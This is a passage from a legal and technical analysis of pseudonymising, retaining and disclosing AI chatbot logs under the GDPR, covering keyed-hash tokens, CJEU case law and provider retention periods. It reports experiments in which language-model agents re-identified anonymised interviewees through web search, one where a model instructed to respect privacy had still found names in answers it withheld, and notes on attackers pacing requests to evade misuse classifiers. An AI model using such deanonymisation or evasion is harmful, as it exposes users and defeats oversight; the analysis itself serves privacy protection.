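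The controller first decides whom it wants to prevent from identifying people. The EDPB calls this group, together with its systems and the information available to it, the "pseudonymisation domain". The domain can be one team, an outside contractor, or anyone who might break in. A small team is the easiest case because the controller can restrict what its members can look up.

People inside the domain must not be able to reconstruct what the controller removed, link the data to other data about the same person except as the controller intended, or recognise the person elsewhere from what they have learned. The last condition is hard to meet for chat logs, because a reviewer who reads about a colleague's divorce may well recognise her at work.

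One of the EDPB's examples is close to a medical chatbot. An app gives advice on symptoms, and a quality control team checks whether the advice was sound. The team receives a pseudonym, the symptoms sorted into categories, the advice and the user's feedback, but never learns who the user is. If the advice was dangerous, the team passes the pseudonym and a warning to the operations staff, who can look up the user and forward the warning.

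The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 28 February 2025, partly to take account of new case law. In June 2026 it listed the consultation as closed, and no final version seems to have followed. One passage already looks out of date, because it treats pseudonymised data as personal even if somebody else holds the key. The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled that whether such data is personal depends on who has it. *EDPB Reconsiders Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation After SRB* (Steenbruggen, 2026) reports that the EDPB held a stakeholder event on the consequences in December 2025.

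### A keyed hash, step by step

Suppose a provider wants its misuse reviewers to work without knowing whose chats they read. It could do the following:

1. The provider generates a random secret key, k, and gives it to an identity team that does not review conversations.
2. When a chat arrives, the identity team's server computes a token, t = HMAC(k, a), where a is the account identifier. HMAC is a standard keyed hash, a function that turns any input into a short code and that nobody can practically run backwards. The log stores t with the text and leaves out a.
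3. Classifiers group sessions by token, because the same account gets the same token as long as the key stays the same. If one token has 400 versions of a forbidden request, that looks like an attack whoever sent them.
4. A classifier flags a token, and a reviewer opens the conversation. If it was a false alarm, the reviewer clears it without learning a name.
5. If the reviewer needs the name, two other people must approve a written request, one of them from outside the safety team.
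6. The identity team finds the account and records that it did so.

The secret key matters because account identifiers are often easy to guess. If the provider hashed email addresses without a key, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for matches. The key must also be hard to guess. The EDPB's example of a bad key is the date the controller pseudonymised the data, since an attacker could try every day of the past ten years in a moment. A random string of 20 letters and digits works well because there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities.

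In step 6, the identity team can find the account by computing the token of every account until one matches, since a hashed token cannot be decrypted. With 100 million accounts and a millionth of a second for each, that takes less than two minutes. But the EDPB recommends slow hash functions of the kind used for passwords, and at a tenth of a second per account, the search would take one processor about 116 days. A provider that has to act quickly would probably keep a protected table of tokens and accounts, or encrypt the identifier instead of hashing it. The EDPB generally prefers one-way functions but accepts encryption where the controller needs to reverse the pseudonymisation easily.

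The EDPB requires only that specifically authorised people carry out the reversal, so the two approvals are an extra safeguard. Many decisions don't require reversal. For example, a reviewer can order the suspension of the account linked to a token, and the identity team's server can carry it out. The provider needs a name mainly to warn a customer that a thief is using their key, to report a crime or to answer a court.

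### How long should a token last?

The EDPB wants controllers to use each pseudonym for as little data as possible and, where they can, to create a new one for every transaction. But much misuse is visible only across many requests, so changing pseudonyms more often hides some of it.

| A new token for each | What monitoring can link | What a reader of the log can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing, unless the text itself gives a link | One request |
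| Session | The steps of one incident, in order | One session |
| Day | Hundreds of jailbreak attempts in an afternoon | One day |
| Month | Most of a three-week campaign, if it doesn't cross a change of key | One month |
| Account | Everything in the log | Everything in the log |

A token that lasts for one session is enough to investigate why the chatbot forwarded the headache message, but misuse monitoring needs a token that lasts at least a day and often longer.

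If the provider changes the key every 30 days and destroys the old one, nobody can use the tokens to follow a user for years, but sessions 30 days or more apart never share a token. Sessions d days apart, where d is less than 30, also have different tokens if the key changes between them. The chance of this is d/30 if the first session is equally likely to fall on any day of the cycle. That is about 23% for sessions a week apart, and 70% for the first and last sessions of a three-week campaign like the one that criminals ran with a stolen key.

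The provider could store two tokens with each session, one from a key that changes on the 1st of the month and one from a key that changes on the 15th. Sessions a week apart would then always share at least one token. But anyone with the whole log could follow a regular user from one token to the next for as long as the records lasted, which would defeat the purpose of changing the keys.

A better solution is for the identity team to keep the old key for one more month. When a classifier flags an account in April, the team can work out its March token and retrieve only that account's earlier sessions. Everyone else's March and April sessions stay unlinked. This works only after a flag, so the provider would still miss an attack that looks innocent in each month and suspicious only when the two are combined.

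Destroying keys can also limit users' right to erasure. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a provider that can show it cannot find someone's records does not have to erase them on request, unless the person supplies information that makes it possible to identify him or her. The EDPB therefore wants controllers to tell people how to obtain their pseudonyms. A chatbot could show users their current token in the settings, although few would write it down.

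### When the text identifies the writer

The keyed hash protects the account field but doesn't change the text of the conversation. People upload CVs and paste in emails that include their signatures. Even someone who never types a name may mention a profession, a town, a rare illness and the age of a child, which together could identify them.

The EDPB calls such details quasi-identifiers, because they identify someone only in combination. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an older calculation that about 87% of the US population has a unique combination of postcode, gender and date of birth. The token makes identification easier by linking messages. One message may mention only the town and another only the profession, but a reader who can link them learns both. This linking lets a classifier recognise an attacker, but it also builds a profile of every other user.

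In several of the EDPB's examples, the controller therefore removes or reduces free text. A hospital analysing its billing leaves out discharge letters, and a web shop leaves out clothing with customer-chosen lettering. The closest example concerns security logs. A company offers online counselling on matters that could expose people to violence if they became known, and wants outside specialists to investigate attacks on its servers. It hashes IP addresses and login credentials with a key, and reduces any content to fragments that reveal nothing about a person except that a query contained them. The specialists may ask for an original IP address if it clearly belongs to the attack.

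This works for an attack on a server, because a fragment of malicious code looks the same whoever sends it. It works less well for a chatbot, where the misuse may lie in the meaning of a whole conversation.

Removing names from the text can also destroy evidence. If the chatbot confused the user's sister with his manager because both are called Anna, a filter that replaces their names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" prevents an investigator from seeing the cause of the mistake in the log.

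### Experiments on re-identification

Language models have made it much easier to work out who wrote a text. Wen and Li (October 2026) measured how well the models do this. They started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had linked to web pages about their work. For each person, a language model used details from those pages to write a fictional interview about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers, then instructed 15 model set-ups to identify each interviewee. Most set-ups could search the web up to ten times per interview.

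The five best named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. For six of the set-ups with web search, high-confidence answers were correct 89–97% of the time, so an attacker could trust those and discard the rest. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people without any search.

Wen and Li tested stronger filters on a sample of transcripts that the models could identify. After they masked the remaining named entities, such as companies and places, at least one model still identified the right person in 85.3% of the transcripts. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

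These figures overstate the risk to an ordinary chatbot user. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence, and their interviews were about work, the subject on which the web has the most information about people. When they examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. The true share could be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic can check who the interviewees were.

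People with unusual public work are easier to identify. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) identified six of 24 interviewees who mentioned specific research projects. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) later identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection of interviews.

However, each invented interview contained only about 800 words from the interviewee, and a month of a user's chats can be many times longer. Lermen and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a change of key. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, treated the parts as separate pseudonymous profiles, and had language models match them. They conclude that obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users in practice. If a man mentions the same headaches, wife and specialist in March and in April, those details can link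 his sessions even if his token has changed.

The results matter most for leaks, because a provider can give its reviewers computers without web access, the attackers' main tool in these experiments, but it can't restrict what a thief uses. If the reviewer is an AI agent, the provider should remove its search tool rather than rely on an instruction to respect privacy. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the model had already found the name in 37% of the answers that withheld it.

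### EDPS v Single Resolution Board

In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on when pseudonymised data count as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency, in 2017. It then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the information linking codes to people.

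Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, press release, 2025). The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

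According to the full judgment, available on Lexploria, a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. Much of what people type into a chatbot therefore relates to them even when the subject is somebody else. Whether it is personal data then depends on whether someone can identify them, and the Court looked at each party separately:

- **The sender.** The SRB had the information to match comments with people, so for the SRB they remained personal data.
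- **The recipient.** The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, on two conditions. Deloitte must be unable to undo the pseudonymisation while it has the comments under its control, and it must also be unable to identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other sources.
- **The duty to inform.** The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

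The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify the authors, but it repeated that a means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. That test depends on the technology available, so the experiments are legally relevant. If an AI agent can name an author after ten web searches, the effort is hardly disproportionate. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation that follow the judgment, under which the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* notes that the means that count can include capabilities available through a third party, which would presumably cover a rented language model.

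For an AI provider's own log, the judgment changes little. The provider is in the SRB's position because it holds the key, and giving the key to a separate team doesn't change that, since both teams belong to the same controller. An outside investigator who receives transcripts labelled with tokens is in Deloitte's position, but the transcripts would often fail the second condition because of their content. A spreadsheet of tokens, times and classifier scores is much more likely to pass.

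### Customer-held logs and safety signals

A log that a clinic keeps under its own encryption keys is personal data for the clinic. If neither the AI provider's staff nor its software can obtain a key, the provider can plausibly argue that, for the stored log, its position is like Deloitte's or stronger, because it cannot read the text. That argument fails whenever the provider's systems read the letters, including the names, which they do to answer and, if the provider runs the automated checks, to look for misuse. If the provider stores the log and could decrypt it for a court, it has the means to identify people and probably holds personal data throughout. In any case, the clinic must tell patients about the provider when it collects their data.

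A safety signal on a consumer account is easier to classify. A label such as "Cyber misuse, high severity" is personal data for the provider when the account has a name and a payment card attached. It remains personal data if the provider stores it under a token, for the same reason that the log does.

Business accounts are less clear. Suppose the clinic sends an employee code with every request so that the provider can count alerts per person. The provider sees only that employee 17 triggered two alerts, and may have no realistic way to find out who that is. But the Court also held that when a controller passes impersonal data to someone who can identify the person, the data can become personal for the recipient, and are then indirectly personal for the controller too. The clinic knows who employee 17 is, so a provider that sends it the alert should treat the alert as personal data, especially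 since the employee could lose their job over it.

### What pseudonymisation earns in law

Pseudonymisation counts towards compliance with Article 25, and with Article 32 on security. It also counts in the balancing test for legitimate interests. In the counselling example, the EDPB accepts that the users' interests might override the company's if the specialists could identify them, and that pseudonymisation may reverse that result. Pseudonymisation can also help show that a new use of the data is compatible with the original purpose. After a leak, it may reduce the harm enough that the provider need not inform every user, although the EDPB warns that a thief can still read the content.

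The provider gets these benefits only to the extent that the measure works. A keyed hash protects a table of scores well, but a month of readable text much less. The EDPB adds that pseudonymisation alone will normally not be enough to satisfy either article.

Pseudonymised logs are still subject to the GDPR. The provider needs a legal basis for keeping the conversations, though the EDPB (2025) confirms that it needs no separate one for pseudonymising them. It also needs an exception that allows it to process any health data in them. Users keep their rights of access and erasure as long as the provider can find their records. If an employee identifies a user from a pseudonymised log without authorisation, that is a personal data breach.

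A provider that stores account names next to chat text will find this hard to defend under Article 25, because classifiers work equally well with pseudonymous tokens, and creating them with a keyed hash costs very little. A provider that uses tokens must still justify keeping the text and the number of days it keeps it.

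## How much to keep, and for how long

The GDPR sets no specific retention period for chat logs, and the AI Act's six-month minimum covers only the event logs of high-risk systems. Each provider therefore chooses its own retention periods and must be able to justify them.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for consumers, and a companion page gives those for businesses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* cover the other two big consumer chatbots. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives the periods for developers who use the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out the different rules for its customers.

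The table gives the periods that the companies published between June and November 2026, except those for the Gemini API, which date from February. A dash means the company gives no separate period.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | After the user deletes them | Flagged conversations | Conversations used for training | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 7 years if flagged |
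| Claude API | Up to 30 days, but at least 30 for Covered Models | – | Up to 2 years | – | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires it | – | – |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most features | – | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Not used unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, in the same log |
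| Gemini apps | 18 months by default; 72 hours with saving off | Chats that a person has reviewed stay for up to 3 years | Longer if abuse prevention requires it | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | – |
| Gemini API | 55 days | – | – | Abuse log not used | – |
| Google Cloud, standard models | No routine abuse log | – | Up to 90 days | Abuse log not used | – |

The 30-day period recurs, but it does not always start at the same point. It starts when an API request arrives, but for consumers using Claude or ChatGPT it starts only when they delete the chat. If the man with the headaches never deletes his chat, his message may still be stored in three years.

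A provider could let a user reread old chats indefinitely while preventing its classifiers and reviewers from accessing chats more than a month old. Neither company's retention page describes such a limit.

Deletion can also be incomplete. If the man saved a photo of his prescription to his ChatGPT library, the photo stays there after he deletes the chat. OpenAI also has an API feature that stores whole conversations, with an abuse monitoring period of "until deleted". If a clinic built a tool on this feature and later abandoned the tool, patients' letters could stay on OpenAI's servers for years.

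Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about how long it keeps API conversations. Its privacy pages give 30 days as the standard period, but its developer documentation says it does not keep conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. For those models, Anthropic promises to keep conversations for "at least 30 days" and then delete them. Safety staff can rely on that minimum, but the storage limitation principle requires a maximum.

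All three companies also reserve the right to keep data for longer. Anthropic may do so "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy", and OpenAI and Google have similar clauses about harm, security and abuse. Some flexibility is reasonable, since an investigation can outlast any fixed period. But a user cannot tell from these clauses when a conversation will be deleted, and a regulator could ask who decides on an extension and when it ends.

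According to an older Anthropic document, the company kept flagged prompts from business customers for 90 days and feedback for ten years. It now keeps those prompts for up to two years and feedback for five years. A regulator could fairly ask what Anthropic learned that made 90 days too short.

### What the courts have said about time

The leading case on storing data for too long is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and fix the errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian regulator fined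 Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

The Court did not object in principle to the copy, because correcting errors in a customer database helps a company serve those customers. But Digi could keep the copy only for as long as the tests and corrections required. The controller must be able to show that it met this limit, and storage that was lawful at first can become unlawful over time. Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the database was irrelevant.

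Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then upheld the finding on storage limitation but not the one on purpose limitation, and that the regulator reduced the fine to 80 million forints.

Suppose an engineer copies three weeks of chats to find out why a classifier misses phishing emails. Under *Digi*, the company must delete the copy once the classifier works, even if it can keep the original log for another week. Making the copy may also be harder to justify than in Digi's case, because the Court had seen nothing to suggest that Digi's data were sensitive.

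*Digi* also makes it difficult to keep every flagged conversation for two years. A provider keeps a flagged conversation to find out whether the user broke the rules, and to act if so. Once a reviewer has decided that the man with the headaches was only worried about his tablets, the provider no longer needs his conversation for that purpose. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for "up to" two years, so it may already delete some cleared ones earlier, but it does not promise to.

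In *Schrems v Meta* (Case C-446/21, *Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, 2024), the CJEU held that data minimisation prevents a social network from aggregating and analysing, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it obtains "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". Stopping ransomware is a better reason to keep data than advertising, so the Court might well allow more for misuse monitoring. But a provider that treats a question about headaches and a request for malware identically still makes no distinction as to type of data.

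In one case, the Court did set a specific time limit. German credit agencies kept records of people's discharge from bankruptcy for longer than the public register, which deletes them after six months. JD Supra reports that the Court ruled this unlawful because a discharge is of existential importance to the person. No public register provides a comparable limit for chats, but the reasoning suggests that the harm a record can do affects how long a private company may keep it, which matters for a label such as "suspected fraud".

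Another ruling concerned a law that let police keep the biometric and genetic data of people convicted of intentional offences until those people died. Agence Europe reports that the Court required periodic checks on whether the police still needed the data. Police forces have their own data protection rules, so the ruling does not apply directly to AI companies. But a provider that keeps scores for seven years on people no court has convicted would find it hard to explain why it never checks whether it still needs those scores.

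### Why the telecoms cases apply only by analogy

The Court has said much more about retention in cases on phone and internet records. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) traces these cases back to *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). In that case, the Court annulled an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that the police could use it against serious crime. Traffic data shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The Court objected, among other things, that the directive did not vary the period according to the type of data, its relevance or the person concerned.

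Germany later tried much shorter periods. The CJEU's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022) describes the German law, which required companies to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law excluded the content of messages, the websites people visited and calls to certain crisis helplines. Opening the data required two authorised people. The Court still found these rules contrary to EU law, as eucrim's *CJEU* explains.

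Keeping full conversations for 30 days is not necessarily unlawful just because keeping location data for four weeks is. The location data cases interpret Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, which limits the laws that member states may pass, and an AI provider that keeps logs for its own reasons is not acting under such a law. The Directive also covers communications services, and a chatbot is probably not one. The telecoms data covered practically the whole population and were meant for the police, who can put people in prison, whereas a chatbot provider mainly closes accounts, and people can use another chatbot or none.

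The comparison is less favourable to providers on content, which they keep and Germany had excluded. An expert group advising the European Commission has recommended that a new retention law cover "service providers of any kind that could provide access to electronic evidence". If the EU passed such a law and it covered chatbots, the telecoms cases would become directly relevant to what the state may order.

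The cases are a useful model for designing a log, even if they apply only by analogy. In the Irish case *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (C-140/20, 2022), the CJEU explained what states may order instead of blanket data retention.

One option is targeted retention, which covers people or places with an objective link, even an indirect one, to serious crime. It must be limited in time, though the state can extend it if the need continues. When governments complained that such targets are hard to define, the Court answered that this difficulty did not justify making general retention the rule. AI providers can expect the same answer if they say that sorting accounts by risk is too complicated.

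The other option is expedited retention, or a "quick freeze". When a crime has occurred or is reasonably suspected, an authority can order a company to preserve data it already has. The freeze can start at the first stage of an investigation. It can cover data about people who are not suspects, such as the victim and the victim's social or professional circle, if objective factors suggest that the data could help investigate the crime.

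### Security logs in France

French providers also have official figures for a different kind of log, security logs. In 2021 the CNIL recommended that organisations normally keep these for six months to a year, and it accepted up to three years in some cases if the organisation can justify it.

A provider cannot simply apply these periods to conversations. The CNIL was writing about records of who used a system, when, and what they did there, and those records reveal far less about a person than a month of chats does.

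The periods do suit the record of which reviewers opened which conversations. That record should outlast the conversations, because a user may learn only months later that an employee was snooping. The German telecoms law likewise required companies to delete their access records after a year.

### A provider with a million conversations a day

A provider that handles one million conversations a day and keeps them all for 30 days holds 30 million at any time. Keeping them for seven days instead would reduce that to seven million.

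Suppose an attacker spreads a campaign evenly over 40 days, and the provider discovers it on day 40. A 30-day log contains 75% of the campaign's traffic, and a seven-day log contains 17.5%. Neither log covers the first week, so an investigator can't use them to find out which organisations the attacker targeted then.

Two other designs do better than the plain seven-day log without storing much more.

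| What the provider keeps | Conversations held at any time | Share of the campaign left on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 30 million | 75% |
| Everything for 7 days | 7 million | 17.5% |
| Everything for 7 days, and the riskiest 2% for 30 | 7.46 million | 75%, if the attacker's account enters the riskier group by day 17 |
| Everything for 7 days, with a freeze on the attacker's account on day 10 | Slightly more than 7 million | 92.5% |

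The third design keeps 20,000 conversations a day for 23 extra days, which adds 460,000 stored conversations. When the account enters the riskier group on day 17, the log still goes back to day 11, as the 30-day log does on day 40. In the fourth design, the account looks suspicious on day 10, and the provider stops deleting its data while it investigates, so it has all the account's data from day 4 onwards.

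A provider that keeps logs for seven days but becomes suspicious early can therefore preserve more of the evidence than one that keeps them for 30 days but notices nothing until day 40. But if nothing about the account looks odd until then, the extra designs do not help, and the longer log is clearly better.

A store of flagged conversations can consist mostly of innocent ones. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day, and the provider keeps them for two years, accumulating 730,000. If ten conversations a day involve real misuse and the classifier catches 80% of them, eight of each day's 1,000 flags are correct. The other 992 are false positives, so over 99% of the stored conversations involve no misuse.

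### Tiers by risk

Some providers already vary retention by risk. For its standard models, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For models it calls "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days, although some customers can obtain an exemption. These models include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and several of OpenAI's.

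Keeping a few conversations for a long time can mean storing much less data than keeping all of them for a short time. If the hypothetical provider keeps 1,000 flagged conversations a day for 90 days, it stores 90,000, compared with 30 million if it keeps every conversation for the shorter period.

A model's abilities are a crude measure of risk, because most people who use a powerful model ask it ordinary questions. A provider could also consider which tools the model used and the account's age and recent classifier scores. But it has to test these criteria for bias. If a classifier gives higher scores to people who write in Arabic, for example, the provider will keep their conversations longer without a good reason. The Court required targeting criteria to be objective and non-discriminatory, and a provider would be wise to do the same.

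### Deleting cleared flags early

If reviewers at the hypothetical provider decided every flagged case within 14 days and deleted the text of those they cleared, the number of stored conversations would fall from 730,000 to about 20,000. Of these, 5,840 would be real cases of misuse and 13,888 would be innocent conversations awaiting a decision.

But people have to read the flagged conversations. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews a day would take about ten full-time employees, and 992 of the conversations they read would be innocent. The husband might rather have his conversation stored unread for two years than have a stranger read about his marriage tomorrow. A provider can reduce this intrusion by using a second, more accurate classifier to clear the obvious mistakes, so that people review only the rest.

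It could also let flags expire unless someone confirms them. If unconfirmed flags lasted 90 days and reviewers confirmed all the real cases, the store would hold about 95,000 conversations, and nobody would have to open the least serious ones.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared 5% of the real cases, the provider would lose the text of about 146 of them a year. Waiting a short time before deleting the text of a cleared flag would let a colleague check a sample, and would affect privacy much less than keeping the text for two years. Safety teams may also want to keep false alarms to improve the classifier, but that is a separate purpose and needs its own justification and retention period.

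### Scores without text

A provider can delete the text after seven days and keep only a token for the account, the date and a score. Whether that is enough depends on the attack. Suppose the classifier flags an account once it can see 60 suspicious requests. If an attacker sends r of these a day and the log covers w days, the classifier flags the account when

r × w ≥ 60.

Misuse monitoring with a seven-day log catches anyone who sends at least 8.6 suspicious requests a day, and with a 30-day log, anyone who sends at least two. The extra 23 days help only against attackers between those rates, because the seven-day log is enough to catch faster ones and even the 30-day log misses slower ones. An attacker who knows the retention period can slow down to avoid detection, but a longer period makes the attack take longer.

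However, the provider can count to 60 without the text, and would catch the same accounts if it kept only the scores for 30 days. It needs old text to detect attacks like the two separate questions about hacking, which would both score low.

Google Cloud uses an intermediate method for its own frontier models, creating what it calls anonymised "shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping pieces of a text. Two near-identical prompts share most of their shingles, so a program can recognise hundreds of variations on one jailbreak by comparing shingles. This works less well when an attacker rewrites each request completely, and an unusual phrase in a shingle could still identify someone.

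Scores need a retention limit too. If the invented provider kept the scores of flagged conversations for seven years, it would hold more than 2.5 million, nearly all for innocent conversations. The text would be deleted after two years, so for the remaining five nobody could check whether a score was right. If a user disputed a ban, neither side could use the conversation as evidence. Marking cleared scores as such, or deleting them along with the text, would avoid most of these problems.

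### Freezing data after an incident

A freeze suspends the normal deletion schedule for particular records. It suits incident investigation especially well, because the provider can routinely keep little data and still preserve a full session once it learns of an incident.

How much data the provider should keep depends on the incident. If the chatbot forwarded the headache message to the employer, the provider needs only that session. If a thief used a customer's API key, it needs all the traffic on that key until someone can separate the customer's legitimate requests from the thief's. If a model update seems to have caused the fault, it may need sessions from other users who had the same version and tool. Like the victims and acquaintances whose data a state may freeze, most of those users did nothing wrong.

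To stop a freeze from becoming a permanent archive, the provider should record the reason for it, the accounts and dates it covers, who approved it, and when it will end. It should end on that date unless someone renews it. If the investigation finds that 19 of 20 frozen accounts were unrelated to the incident, the provider should release those 19 from the freeze at once.

The ordinary retention period still has to cover the usual delay between an event and the first sign of trouble. That delay may be a few days for a forwarded email, because the employer replies or the user notices. It may be months for a slow espionage campaign, in which case a 30-day log would also be too short.

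### Evidence for 30 days instead of seven

The hypothetical provider would need to explain why it holds 23 million more conversations than a seven-day log would contain. Three-week attacks do not justify keeping the extra conversations if an early alarm and a freeze on deletion would have preserved the evidence.

More useful evidence may already exist in the provider's access records, such as the tamper-proof log described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. A provider can use these records to check how old each conversation was when a reviewer opened it. If reviewers almost never open anything older than five days, the other 25 days of a 30-day retention period are hard to defend, unless classifiers rely on the older text to raise alarms. The provider would have to test that separately by rerunning the classifiers on shorter logs.

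For each serious case, the provider should record the dates of the first relevant request and the first alarm, and the oldest text that changed the outcome. It should also ask whether scores alone, a higher-risk tier or an earlier freeze would have been enough. Suppose it had 50 serious cases last year. In 44 of them, the first alarm came within a week of the first request. In four more, 30 days of scores would have revealed the attack. Only the other two required text more than seven days old.

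The provider could then tell a regulator that the longer log made a difference in two cases a year. Many people would accept the extra storage if one case was an attempt to make a biological weapon, but few would if both were spam networks. The figures could also support 30 days of retention for one product or model and seven for another, for example if both cases came from API accounts with access to hacking tools.

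Even if none of the 50 cases had required older text, the sample is small enough that the true share requiring it could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample also excludes attacks that nobody noticed, so the provider would still need to test with staged attacks, including slow ones.

Other companies' retention periods are weaker evidence, because each company has different users and none has published what misuse its period allows it to catch. After *Digi*, the provider has to show that it needs to keep logs for as long as it does. If it has never measured the difference between keeping them for seven days and for 30, the uncertainty counts against the longer period.

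## Whether stored logs stay within their purpose

Even if a provider can justify its full retention period, others may want the logs for different purposes. Publishers may want them as evidence, police for an investigation, and the provider's own engineers to improve a product.

### Chats that users had deleted

On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT data that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and hoped to find their articles in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as API customers with such an agreement, whose prompts OpenAI had never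 stored.

If the man with the headaches had deleted his chat on 1 June, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but the order required OpenAI to keep it. The change of purpose was even clearer for API customers. OpenAI keeps a 30-day log of their requests to monitor for abuse, and that log was now potential evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles.

OpenAI appealed the order and moved the data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025. After that, it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, although its answers to users in June had made no exception for Europeans. It continued to store some April to September data from users elsewhere because the publishers still wanted it.

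In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations. Within three months, according to the second part of Christakis's study, the demand had grown to include another 108 million, all de-identified. Nearly all of the users in these conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, OpenAI allegedly redacted so much of the sample that the court called it unusable. The publishers also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised chats to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other people's copyright. If so, OpenAI had put its users' conversations to a second use before any court did. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the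 court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools. A company in this position risks punishment if it deletes too many logs, but its users may criticise it for keeping them.

### How the GDPR treats a foreign court order

Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse to erase data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The exception also covers claims outside European courts, so OpenAI could invoke it for a lawsuit in New York, but only for the data necessary to that lawsuit. A copyright dispute about how often a chatbot repeats articles hardly requires keeping every deleted conversation, including unrelated ones, when a sample could answer the question. The publishers could reply that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete their chats, which would bias a sample drawn only from the chats that remain. That is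 a fair reason to preserve some deleted chats for a while, but a weak one for preserving all of them indefinitely.

The exception also removes only the user's right to erasure, so the provider still needs a legal basis under Article 6 for keeping the logs. Since an American court order is not a legal obligation under that article, the provider would have to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court and weigh that against the interests of millions of users who have no part in the case.

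Under Article 48, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An order to preserve data where they are doesn't clearly fall under this article, but an order to hand over 20 million chats would if they included European ones. Article 48 leaves other grounds for transfer open, including one in Article 49 for legal claims. That ground covers necessary and occasional transfers, so it is a poor fit for bulk disclosure.

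Article 48 does not bind American courts. In 1987, in a case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that American courts may order a party to produce evidence even if foreign law forbids it. A company with European users can therefore face two incompatible duties. The simplest solution is a court order that excludes European users, which OpenAI eventually obtained.

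European courts can order disclosure too. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a Swedish builder had kept a staff register for tax inspections, and its customer wanted the register as evidence of how many hours people had worked. The CJEU allowed such a change of purpose in principle, but required the national court to weigh the workers' interests and to consider pseudonymising the register or restricting who could see it. A European judge deciding whether to order disclosure of chat logs would have to weigh the interests of the man's wife in the same way and consider the same protections.

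### Contractors who read chats

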